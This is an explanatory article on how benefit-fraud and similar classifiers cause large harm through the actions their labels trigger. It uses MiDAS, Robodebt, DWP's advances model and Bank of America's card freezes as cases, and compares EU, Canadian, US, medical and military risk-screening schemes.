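# How AI systems that only classify can cause large harm, and how to assess its limits

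## What a classifier does and why its risk is thought to be limited

A classifier assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of categories, and the assigned category is the case's label. A spam filter, for example, sends every message to either the inbox or the junk folder. Classifiers also have more serious uses. Public agencies use them to pick out benefit claims that look fraudulent, hospitals to rate emergency patients as urgent or routine, and online platforms to mark posts as allowed or banned. Some classifiers learn from past cases, some are language models working from instructions, and some are just written rules.

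Welfare agencies increasingly use classifiers. In late 2026, Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia had paid for AI tools that flag possible errors in food-assistance cases. Officials and vendors often treat such tools as low risk because the output is only a label and someone else decides what to do about it. That reasoning is right in some settings, but in others it preceded very large harm, so anyone who assesses a classifier has to ask how much damage that classifier could do before anybody stops it.

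### From a claim to a label

Dana, an invented claimant, has lost a job and applied for a monthly benefit. The first payment is weeks away, so Dana asks for an advance on it to cover the rent. In the request, Dana gives a date of birth, an address and a bank account, and states whether there is a partner. A model trained on earlier requests and their outcomes converts these data into a score from 0 to 1, here 0.83. A high score means that the request resembles past frauds, but it gives no information about what Dana intends.

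The agency has set a threshold of 0.80, and requests that score above it, including Dana's, receive the label "suspected fraud". Nothing has happened to Dana yet. The effect on Dana depends on the downstream action, which is anything a person or a system does because of the label. At this agency, software holds the payment and queues the request for an officer, who will look at the documents and then pay or refuse.

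Dana is honest, so the label is a false positive, a label applied to a case that should not have it. Another applicant, using a stolen identity, scores 0.61 and receives the money the same day. This is a false negative, a case that should have been labeled but was not. The agency could catch the thief by lowering the threshold to 0.60, but it would then also delay many more people like Dana. Unless the scores separate honest and dishonest applicants perfectly, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

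The base rate is the share of all requests that are fraudulent, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are fraudulent. When fraud is rare, an accurate model can have low precision, though people tend to expect it to be high. Honest applicants then far outnumber fraudulent ones, so a model that wrongly flags only a small share of honest applicants can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

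Dana's request closely resembles those handled by a real system, which the UK's Department for Work and Pensions describes in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people on low incomes, and new claimants can ask for an advance on their first payment. The model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent and labels the request as high risk or not. Staff then review the requests that score above a threshold, according to the legal magazine Counsel.

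DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025, and it estimates the fraud and error among them at between nothing and £60 million, so even the department has only a loose idea of the base rate. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment from July of that year, reports a form of precision: the share of high-risk requests that a human decision maker confirmed as fraudulent. This measure treats the decision maker's verdict as correct, which is probably unavoidable. The assessment also rates the model as around three times more effective at finding fraud risk than random selection. That is a real gain, but precision could still be low if only a very small share of all requests are fraudulent.

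### Rules, data matching and machine learning

Dana's score came from machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Two older methods can produce the same label. With fixed rules, a person writes the condition for a flag, such as not answering a questionnaire within ten days. Data matching compares two records about one person, such as the income reported to the benefits office and the income on a tax return, and flags the case if they differ. Many systems combine these methods.

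The distinction matters because several of the best-known scandals involved little or no machine learning. The law professor Michele Gilman (2026) compares three of them in *Code and Consequences*. Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in 2013, which appears to have used simple rules to search for discrepancies between data sources. It spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, so someone who had truthfully reported a week without work seemed to have hidden income. MiDAS then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. Australia's Robodebt scheme matched benefit payments against tax returns and made a similar averaging mistake. Of the three, only the Dutch childcare-benefit system had machine-learning elements, which were meant to predict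 from past data which sort of person was likely to cheat.

These cases are good evidence of what follows from a label, but we can learn very little from them about how often a modern model errs. Reviewers in Michigan examined more than 22,000 of the MiDAS fraud findings and judged 93 percent of them wrong. Those errors came from a bad averaging rule, badly converted data and a questionnaire that many people never saw. A trained model might do far better or fail in some quite different way, and only tests of that model can show which. Its labels could still have the same consequences, because Michigan seized tax refunds and garnished wages on the basis of fraud findings and could have done so whatever method had produced them.

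### The containment claim

The containment claim is that a system which only classifies can do only limited harm. It is worth stating in its strongest form because the people who make it often describe their systems correctly.

The classifier that scores Dana has only two possible outputs, whereas a chatbot can produce almost any sentence, so the agency can write down before launch what will happen after each output. The classifier also cannot move money, write to a landlord or open a prosecution itself. It can affect Dana only through another system or person, which the agency can inspect and control separately. A human officer makes the decision and can look at documents that the model never had. An error about Dana affects only one case, because the next applicant gets a fresh score from fresh data. Mistakes in both directions are scattered among many people instead of affecting everyone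 at once.

DWP's account of the Advances model is about the best official version of this argument. The employee who handles a referral sees no risk rating and does not know the model sent it. Randomly chosen requests go into the same queue to guard against reviewer bias. A refused applicant may ask again, and the refusal does not settle the underlying benefit claim. When staff approve a request the model flagged, the median delay is one day longer than for requests approved automatically.

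The classifier also spares most applicants a face-to-face appointment, which DWP used to require of every Universal Credit claimant before it paid an advance. There was real fraud to detect. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* cites a National Audit Office figure of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in a year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

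This is a respectable case, but the one-day median covers less than it seems to. It doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and it includes only people whom staff later approved, so it leaves out honest applicants whom an officer wrongly refused.

Many others rely on the claim. Lilian Greenwood, answering for DWP in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), wrote that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because the Advances model does refer requests to an employee, who then decides. Bradley (2026) reports in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* that ACC, New Zealand's public injury insurer, maintains that its tool simply flags cases for a human to review. Hoffmann (2025) notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the vendor of NarxCare, which scores patients'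 risk of opioid misuse for American doctors and pharmacists, likewise stresses that the score should inform decisions and not automate them. Lawmakers have accepted a narrow form of the argument. The EU AI Act's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* lists classifying incoming documents among tasks that "pose only limited risks".

### Where the claim holds

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, runs a language model over about 25,000 scanned letters a day, according to its *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. One part of the service looks for people who may need urgent help, for instance because a letter mentions suicide or domestic violence, and puts them on a daily list for trained staff. The other gives each remaining letter one of nine topic labels, such as "change of address". Neither part influences who is entitled to a benefit,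 and casework continues as before.

That last condition matters most, because it means that a letter from someone in danger still gets its usual handling if the scanner misses it. DWP did little testing before launch. It used at least fifteen synthetic documents for each theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters, with daily manual checks once the service was running. So little testing would be alarming for a system that stopped payments. Here, the limit on harm depends mostly on staff continuing to read the unflagged mail as carefully as they did before, rather than on the scanner's accuracy, and somebody would have to check that the office's staff still do this.

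Besides the flagging tool, ACC has a second system that shows another way a classifier's risk can be limited. According to ACC's *How we assess claims*, it scores each new injury claim using 12 million earlier ones and accepts the straightforward claims automatically. It cannot decline a claim, and people assess any it does not accept. A wrong acceptance costs the insurer money, but the worst the system can do to a claimant is leave the claim with a human assessor, who would have assessed it without the system anyway.

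In both systems, a wrong label leaves a person roughly where they would have been without the classifier. Dana's case is different because the agency's software withholds the money as soon as the label appears. DWP once did the same. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describes how the department paused payment on high-scoring claims while a human reviewed them. In January 2024 the DWP official Neil Couling told MPs that the department had changed its approach after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, and Big Issue reported the end of automatic suspensions. DWP insisted to Big Issue that a member of staff had always made the final decision on fraud or error. That can be true even though claimants had already gone without the money by the time someone decided. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K said that suspensions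 by the review team could last for months.

So a classifier cannot act by itself, but the system around it may be able to. Hoffmann reached a related conclusion after studying more than 200 incidents in a public database of AI harms. The risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, and many of the incidents involved single-purpose systems. Some systems did damage while working exactly as intended, because they did not suit the setting. The database depends on press reports, so it can show that such harm happens but not how often.

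### What "unbounded" means

A classifier's harm is unbounded if nobody set a limit on it in advance, or if nobody enforced the limit they had set. Unbounded harm can still be finite. MiDAS could never have accused more people than were unemployed in Michigan, but nothing in its design would have stopped it at a thousand accusations or ten thousand. Appeals that reached administrative judges had given the agency ample warning by 2014, Gilman writes, but Michigan stopped the automated findings only in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press. By then it had accused more than 40,000 people.

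A harm bound is the most harm a system can do before someone stops it, under stated assumptions. Dana's agency might limit its software to holding 200 payments a week and have it release each held payment after three days unless an officer has found evidence of fraud. Those limits are bounds if the software enforces both of them. DWP's one-day median only measures what has happened so far, so it is not a bound. DWP also withholds figures on how often and on what scale it uses the Advances model, so outsiders can't work out how many people the delay affects.

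Harm can grow in three ways, and limiting one does little to limit the others. One way is by reaching more people. A caseworker who misunderstood income averaging would wrong only the people in one caseload, whereas Robodebt applied the same faulty calculation to more than 526,000 people. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that harms from AI may occur "at a huge scale and very quickly".

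The harm to each person can also grow without any change to the classifier. The same label can lead to a day's wait or a large fine, depending on what the agency does with it. Michigan demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, and many claimants faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000.

The time to correction runs from the wrong label to the end of its effects on the person, which may come long after the agency has switched the system off. People in Michigan struggled to find work because fraud findings appeared in their background checks. The state began refunding money in 2017, and one class action over the findings ended in a $20 million settlement in 2024, nine years after the automated accusations stopped.

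## Deciding whether a classifier needs a full assessment

Working out how much harm a classifier could do takes time, and a spam filter doesn't warrant much of it. An agency that runs dozens of classifiers needs a quick way to identify the ones that need a full assessment. Lawmakers, regulators and engineers have built several screening methods for this. All of them sort systems by the consequences of an error, but they differ in which consequences they include, so the same classifier can rate high on one and low on another.

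Suppose Dana's agency buys a second classifier for people who already receive the benefit. Every month it uses each claimant's household, earnings and payment history to score their claim and label it "review" or "no action". An officer looks into the "review" claims and decides whether to change or stop the benefit. The agency has not yet decided whether to keep paying people during a review. This choice doesn't change the model, but it can change the tool's rating under four of the five schemes below.

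### The EU AI Act and its exemptions

The EU AI Act rates a system's risk mainly by its purpose. An annex lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from education to border control. One entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A high-risk system is still legal, but its provider, usually the company that developed it, has to manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it.

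Article 6(3) releases a provider from those duties if the system has a listed use but poses no significant risk of harm. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one. The examples below come from the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released on 19 May 2026.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
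- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by tidying the wording of a finished promotion report.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, as when a school checks whether a teacher has graded inconsistently. It must not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

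Recital 53, in the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, treats document sorting as limited-risk under the first condition. The reasoning is that such software does not affect the substance of a decision or, therefore, its outcome. If the UK were still in the EU, the nine topic labels that DWP puts on scanned letters would easily meet this condition. DWP's daily list of people who may need urgent help would be a harder case, because putting someone on it requires a judgment about that person.

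For classifiers that score people, the rule on profiling matters more than any of the four conditions. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances, reliability or behavior. Sorting people by age or height alone is not necessarily profiling, and a customs tool that scores shipping containers is not profiling because it evaluates goods. The agency's new classifier does profile people, since it uses Dana's household and earnings to predict whether Dana's claim is wrong, so it cannot be exempt, however modest its output.

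### How the Commission reads the exemptions

The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders such as "identity documents" can be exempt. It loses the exemption if it ranks documents, hides them, or labels them "useful" or "less useful", since such labels influence the officer's judgment. A tool that helps prepare a decision can also be exempt if it finds the relevant law, but not if it recommends an outcome in the case.

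Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class either. The European Commission reasons that the class depends on the system's purpose, which human review does not change. Human oversight is a duty that comes with the high-risk class, so a provider can't use it to avoid that class. This reasoning contradicts the most common form of the containment claim, that a label is harmless because someone else makes the decision.

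One example in the draft is nearly the same as the agency's tool. Software flags benefit applications that may contain errors or fraud, and a case handler then takes over. The Commission rates this software high-risk because the flag determines which applications face extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The EU's highest court has reasoned similarly about credit scores.

Some of the other examples do depend on human checking. Software that summarizes medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt, on the understanding that the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. Software that summarizes an interview is also exempt, provided the handler was present and can check the summary. These are probably the weakest examples in the draft. A summary that leaves out a diagnosis is harmless only if the handler goes back to the report, and summaries are meant to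 save handlers that work. An assessor has to test whether reviewers do this checking.

The Commission also looks at a pipeline as a whole. The vendor might split the agency's tool into three modules that convert payslips into text, total the earnings, and compare the total with the claim. Each module looks procedural on its own, but if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the Commission treats them as one system, which is high-risk if its purpose is on the list. The same principle applies to AI agents that work together. A module keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and contributes nothing that could influence the examination of a case. This seems right, because the step that caused the harm in MiDAS was an averaging rule that few people would have called a decision.

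The Act might not have covered MiDAS. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision system counts as AI, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Much of Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act for the same reason.

A provider that meets one of the four conditions doesn't have to show separately that its system is safe, and the Commission accepts that some risk may remain. The exemption depends on the kind of task the system performs. Nobody has to estimate how many people a mistake could affect or for how long, so an exempt system may still have no harm bound.

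### What applies now

The guidelines are still a draft. Comments were due by 23 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow, according to the European Commission's consultation page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. An assessor should look for the final text before relying on any of the examples. Even the final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

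The rules for high-risk uses in the annex were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. One of the main reasons for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published only one of the standards for high-risk AI.

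Systems already in use before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. But systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If Dana's agency were in the EU and launched its classifier now, it could run the tool unchanged for more than three years before the high-risk requirements applied.

### Four other screens

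Canada's federal government focuses on the effects of the decision. Before a department puts an automated decision system into service, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The score from its answers places the system at one of four levels. The questions include how easily the department could reverse the effects of a decision and how long those effects would last. The effects are reversible and brief at Level I, likely reversible and short-term at Level II, hard to reverse and ongoing at Level III, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV.

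The Canadian scheme covers handwritten rules as well as machine learning, so a system like MiDAS would have had to go through it in Canada. The rating determines what human involvement is required, much as it does for the Commission. Software may decide without a person directly involved at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

The US Office of Management and Budget took a different approach in M-25-21, its April 2025 memorandum on how federal agencies use AI. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must then test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions about access to important federal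 benefits, but an agency can conclude that a particular tool does not meet the definition. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it would not apply to a state unemployment office like Michigan's.

Medical-device regulators use a grid to categorize software that is itself a medical device. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published it in 2014. The grid combines the software's role (informing care, driving care, or diagnosing or treating) with the patient's situation (non-serious, serious or critical). Software that only informs care for a minor complaint is in Category I, and software that diagnoses or treats a critical condition is in Category IV. Triage counts as driving care because the label determines what happens next, even though a doctor makes the diagnosis. A triage tool for critically ill patients is therefore in Category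 III, one category below software that diagnoses them.

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, also uses a grid. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity and probability, but the probability that software will fail is very hard to estimate. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has. Engineers ask whether the software can cause the hazard by itself, whether someone would have time to step in, or whether it only gives an operator information. They combine the answer with severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most thorough analysis and testing.

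Software that only informs an operator never rates above 3, even if a mistake could kill someone. This is an engineering version of the containment claim, but it is stricter than the usual one because human intervention lowers the rating only if the person can act before the harm occurs. An officer who opens Dana's file three weeks after the money stopped does not meet that condition.

### One tool, five ratings

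The table shows how the agency's classifier might rate under each scheme, depending on what happens to payments during a review. The EU rating closely follows the Commission's example. The other four ratings require some judgment. Of these, the medical and military ratings are only analogies, because those schemes were designed for patients and physical hazards.

| Scheme | What the rating depends on | Payments continue | The label stops payment |
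|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Listed purpose, exemptions, profiling | High-risk | High-risk |
| Canada's assessment | Size, reversibility and duration of effects | Level I or II | Level II, or III if reviews drag on |
| US M-25-21 | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Arguably not high-impact | High-impact |
| Medical-device grid | Software's role and the person's situation | Category I | Category II, or III for people in crisis |
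| MIL-STD-882E | Software's control and the severity of harm | Index 4 | Index 3 |

The EU result is the same in both columns because the tool's purpose is the same. A provider can work out the result before knowing how any agency will use the label, so the EU scheme is predictable but doesn't account for good design. Dana's agency could remove most of the danger by continuing to pay people, and the tool's class would not change.

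The American result is the easiest to manipulate. If payments continue, the officer decides on the evidence and the label only determines whom the officer investigates. The agency can argue that the label is not a principal basis for anything significant, although a long investigation could itself be significant. If the label stops payment, it is the only basis for the stop. But an agency that assesses only the final decision on the benefit could conclude that the system is "not high-impact" in both cases. An assessor should therefore list every action that follows from the label, including temporary ones, and apply the test to each.

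The military index changes because software that stops payments has more control than software that only informs the officer while payments continue. It acts first, and the officer may not be able to undo the damage in time. The index of 3 depends on grading a missed month's income as marginal harm, the second-lowest of the four grades. That grade is too low for a claimant who would lose a home or go without medicine, and a higher one would require much stricter testing. The medical category rises for a similar reason, because people without the money are in a worse situation.

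A low rating is no substitute for a harm bound. If the agency replaced its model with a handwritten rule, the tool would probably fall outside both the EU Act and the American memorandum, which excludes software that only follows rules set by people, even though Dana would notice no difference. Under every scheme except perhaps Canada's, the rating would also be the same whether the agency ran the tool on fifty claimants or five million.

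### Harmful tools that escape and harmless ones that don't

Under the profiling rule in Article 6(3), a classifier that evaluates people for a listed purpose is high-risk whatever its provider thinks, so the article's exemptions mostly benefit tools that handle documents and text. This addresses much of the criticism that the article lets harmful tools escape. European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other civil-society groups made that criticism in September 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. They objected mainly that developers would be judging their own systems.

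The bigger gaps are in the list of uses and the definition of AI. The definition excludes handwritten rules, and the list omits the moderation of online posts. The European Commission excludes tax relief from the entry on benefits, so a family's protection may depend on whether the state supports it with a payment or a tax reduction. A tool built mainly to detect financial fraud is outside the entry on credit scoring, even if a lender later uses its output to judge creditworthiness.

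Tools that only suggest which official should handle a benefit claim don't need a full assessment either. A tool that labels claims for "review" should not qualify for this exemption, because it evaluates claims to decide which ones to label. A vendor might still describe the label as a way of routing cases to the right team, so someone has to check what the tool actually does.

A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the reasons and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In July, however, the European Union stopped requiring providers to include a summary of why their system qualifies in the register entry, so the public can see which exemption a provider claimed but not the argument for it. Losing that information seems worse than having providers write perhaps one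 more paragraph.

The opposite complaint is that wide rules burden harmless tools. According to the same amending law, compliance has been more burdensome than expected, but mainly because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. ACC's automatic acceptance system is better evidence that the rules are too wide. It cannot decline a claim, yet in the EU it would very likely be classed as high-risk, because the Commission treats granting a benefit the same as refusing one.

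The Commission's reason is that an authority may later take back a benefit it granted by mistake. That is a serious harm, as Robodebt showed. But an insurer's system would be classed the same way even if the insurer promised never to reclaim money the system wrongly approved.

Both complaints have merit, but assessing a harmless tool only wastes some staff time, whereas failing to assess another MiDAS could expose tens of thousands of people to false accusations. This favors a screen that sends many tools to full assessment, as long as the assessment is short enough for people to do properly. If an agency must complete the same long form for fifty letter sorters, its staff will soon fill in every form badly, including the one for the tool that stops payments.

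In a more workable screen, the assessor first writes down what happens to a person between the label and the first human decision, for every label, including "no action". If someone has checked that a wrong label leaves people roughly where they would have been without the classifier, a page of reasons is enough, unless the law requires more. Dana's agency could come close to meeting this condition by paying people throughout the review, though it would still have to check that officers don't treat the label itself as evidence. If the agency stops payments because of the label, it needs a full assessment, whatever class the tool falls into.

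## Tracing what each label sets off

A quick screen covers only the events between a label and the first human decision. A full assessment has to trace the whole chain of events, because the largest losses often come several steps after that decision. For example, a held payment can lead to a letter. If the letter goes unanswered, the claim can be closed, which can lead to a debt.

### Drawing up the list

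For every label, the assessor writes down what happens, whether software or a person does it, how soon, whom it affects and what it triggers next. Each triggered action gets its own row. At Dana's agency, the label "review" might make the software hold the next payment the same day and send a letter asking for payslips within 14 days. The hold affects Dana's landlord as well as Dana. If Dana doesn't answer, the software closes the claim on day 15 and creates a debt for the money already paid. The assessor keeps adding rows until an action triggers nothing further or passes to another organization.

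The list also needs rows for "no action" and for every deadline. Deadlines are easy to leave out because they take effect when nobody does anything. If the agency trains its next model on officers' verdicts, that training is also a consequence of the label and needs a row.

The software's settings and logs are better sources for the list of what each label sets off than the procedures manual, which describes what staff are supposed to do. The assessor can then check the list by applying each label to a dummy claim in a test copy of the system and letting the claim run without human intervention. The point where the claim stops shows how far that label can take a person's claim before someone has to act.

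### MiDAS, step by step

In MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, a dummy claim could have gone all the way to the seizure of a tax refund. A federal judge, Lawson (2020), gives a detailed account of the system in *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, after examining its specifications, notices and case records in a lawsuit by five claimants.

The chain usually began with a mismatch between a claimant's benefit record and the wages an employer had reported for the quarter. MiDAS averaged earnings over the quarter's 13 weeks only if the employer had not supplied weekly figures. Suppose someone earned $3,900 in six weeks, lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings for the next seven. MiDAS would assign that person $300 for every week, making the seven honest reports look false. This would not happen to a claimant with the same work history whose employer had supplied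 weekly figures.

The mismatch triggered a questionnaire, which was the only step staff could not perform themselves. It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits. Three of the eight answers to the second question produced a fraud finding even if the claimant had denied intentionally giving false information. One was "I needed the money", and the other two were that someone else had filed or certified the claim.

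| Step | Who acted | Timing | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch or employer's objection | Software or staff | Up to six years after the benefit | Questionnaire |
| Questionnaire | Software | 10 days to reply online, 14 by mail | Fraud finding, if the claimant was silent or chose certain answers |
| Fraud finding | Software, usually at night, or staff using the same decision rules | Notices followed automatically | Repayment, a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, and an end to current benefits |
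| Appeal period | Claimant | 30 days | Demand letter, if the claimant did not appeal |
| Demand letter | Software | Interest of 1 percent a month | Seizure of tax refunds, if the claimant did not pay |
| Seizure of tax refunds | Software sent the requests to the tax authorities | Until the debt was paid | Garnished wages, if refunds did not cover the debt |

Under these rules, a claimant who never saw the questionnaire could owe a collectible debt in about 40 days without anyone at the agency acting. Real cases often took longer. An examiner opened a file on Patti Cahoo in May 2014, and a year later the agency found fraud because Cahoo had not replied. It demanded that Cahoo repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Someone had checked Cahoo's online account 22 times during that year, so the questionnaire was probably visible, but failing to answer a message is poor evidence of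 fraud. Reviewers overturned the finding in 2017.

A federal appeals court gave more weight to the points where this chain could be stopped. According to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a copy of the 2023 ruling, the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no ongoing benefits. Their losses came months or years after the findings, and they had received notices and a right to appeal before then. The court therefore held two agency supervisors immune from the suit, without deciding whether the notices met constitutional standards. A waiting period limits harm if the person knows it has started, but Kristen Mendyk's notices went to a former address, and the agency later collected $5,983.71 from Mendyk's wages and tax refund.

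The case also shows why an assessor should check staff accounts against the logs. The word "batch" in a MiDAS record meant the software had moved the case forward automatically. Hyon Pak's record listed "batch" as closing four cases about four hours after an employee opened them. Yet one employee testified to seeing no sign of automatic adjudication, and another swore to having decided the cases personally.

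Before MiDAS, staff reluctance was an informal limit on fraud findings. A contractor recommended automation to change a culture in which "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because the finding seemed too punitive. That reluctance might have protected some dishonest claimants as well as honest ones, but nobody replaced it with another limit.

### Why the published error rates differ

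Three error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and all three are accurate for the cases they cover.

| Cases reviewed | Number reviewed | Number reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| All cases in the final review | More than 62,000 | About 44,000 | About 70% |

The 93 percent figure comes from the state's first review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it alongside a total of 53,633 flagged cases, so readers could easily apply the rate to all of them. Associated Press (2017) specified that the figure covered automatically decided cases, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gave the exact counts.

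The lower rate comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified and staff had handled to some extent. The overall figure, from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, covers only people who had not appealed. If the final total includes the first review, reviewers later reversed about 23,000 of the other 40,000 cases, or 58 percent, which is higher than the rate in May.

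Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed may still have committed fraud. According to the agency, 72 percent of the reversals in the May figures involved averaged wages. Reviewers reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not cooperate. As Lawson noted, reviewers also reversed every finding based only on a failure to reply. In these cases, the agency had no adequate evidence of fraud when it imposed the penalties. The reversal rate is therefore a good measure of how often the agency punished people without proof, but a rougher measure of how often it punished honest people.

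Even the number of automatic decisions depends on how "automatic" is defined. The agency's progress report gave a figure of more than 20,000, but Lawson cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8 percent of the findings potentially came from automatic adjudication. The state's list held 67,740 people, so that share would be about 10,000. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the agency sometimes counted a case as automatic only if no employee had handled it at any stage. An action list avoids this problem because it records who acts at each step instead of giving the whole case one description.

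### How much money people lost

Fewer people lost money at each step. Only 13 percent of the reversed cases in the May 2017 report involved a refund, because the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had often never collected the penalty. The agency had refunded $722,093 by then. Refunds reached $20.8 million when the review was complete, according to WKAR.

Those refunds leave out much of the damage. People whose penalties were never collected still had a large debt and an official finding of fraud. The state also brought criminal charges against some claimants, and in 2017 it dropped them against 186 people. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr describes foreclosures, repossessed vehicles and bankruptcies among those wrongly accused. It is hard to say how many of these MiDAS caused, because the people it accused had already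 lost their jobs.

The state had a financial interest in the findings. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget, Michigan Public reported. Some of that money came from people who had committed fraud. An assessor should still record who gains from each action, because an agency that profits from a penalty has less reason to look for mistakes.

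In a February 2017 settlement, Michigan agreed to halt collection, according to Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*. The $20 million settlement came from a separate lawsuit, which the state's highest court had limited to people from whom Michigan first took money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and about 3,200 people were to share the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The sum is a poor estimate of the total harm because MiDAS had been issuing findings for 17 months before the cutoff date.

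### Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

In Michigan, a fraud finding took at least 30 days to become a collectible debt. At Bank of America, people usually lost money as soon as they were labeled, as they did when Britain's tax authority suspended Child Benefit payments over travel records. The bank had contracts with 12 states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid cards. When cardholders reported that someone had stolen money from their card, the law required the bank to investigate.

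Reports surged in the summer of 2020, and many were false. According to the *Consent Order* (2022) from the CFPB, the US consumer-finance regulator, from September 28, 2020 the bank ran each report through an automated filter with three indicators of fraud. If a report met any of them, the bank rejected it and froze the account. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that identifying the fraudulent accounts would require a detailed review of each one, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

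The freeze did far more damage than the rejection. Someone who had reported a $200 theft lost access to everything on the card, and the bank refused new benefit payments to the frozen account. A label about one disputed transaction could therefore cut off a person's whole income for weeks or months. Some cardholders faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

In California, the bank generally told cardholders with frozen accounts to verify their identity with the state's employment department, which was also overloaded and had answered and resolved only 1 percent of its calls in August 2020. The bank had not told the department that the freezes were coming. Until March 2021, the only exception was for people whose hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer or the media. From then on, the bank blocked cards instead of freezing accounts and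 let people lift a block by proving their identity to the bank. The filter stayed the same for nearly three more months, so this reduction in harm did not come from better accuracy.

The bank also applied the filter retroactively, reversing refunds for more than 11,000 reports from California that it had already investigated. An action list should therefore show whether a label can reopen finished cases, because otherwise the estimate of how many people are at risk will be much too low.

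In all, the filter rejected about 188,000 reports without further investigation, from more than 100,000 cardholders by the CFPB's count. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. It paid the CFPB $100 million, and the OCC, the national banking regulator, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). In *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, the CFPB estimated that the bank owed customers hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation.

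The CFPB forbade the bank to reject a report or freeze an account solely because of a fraud filter, but it did not forbid the filter itself. Removing an action that a label triggers is often the quickest repair for a dangerous classifier, because making the model accurate takes longer. However, thieves keep access to some accounts while somebody investigates.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

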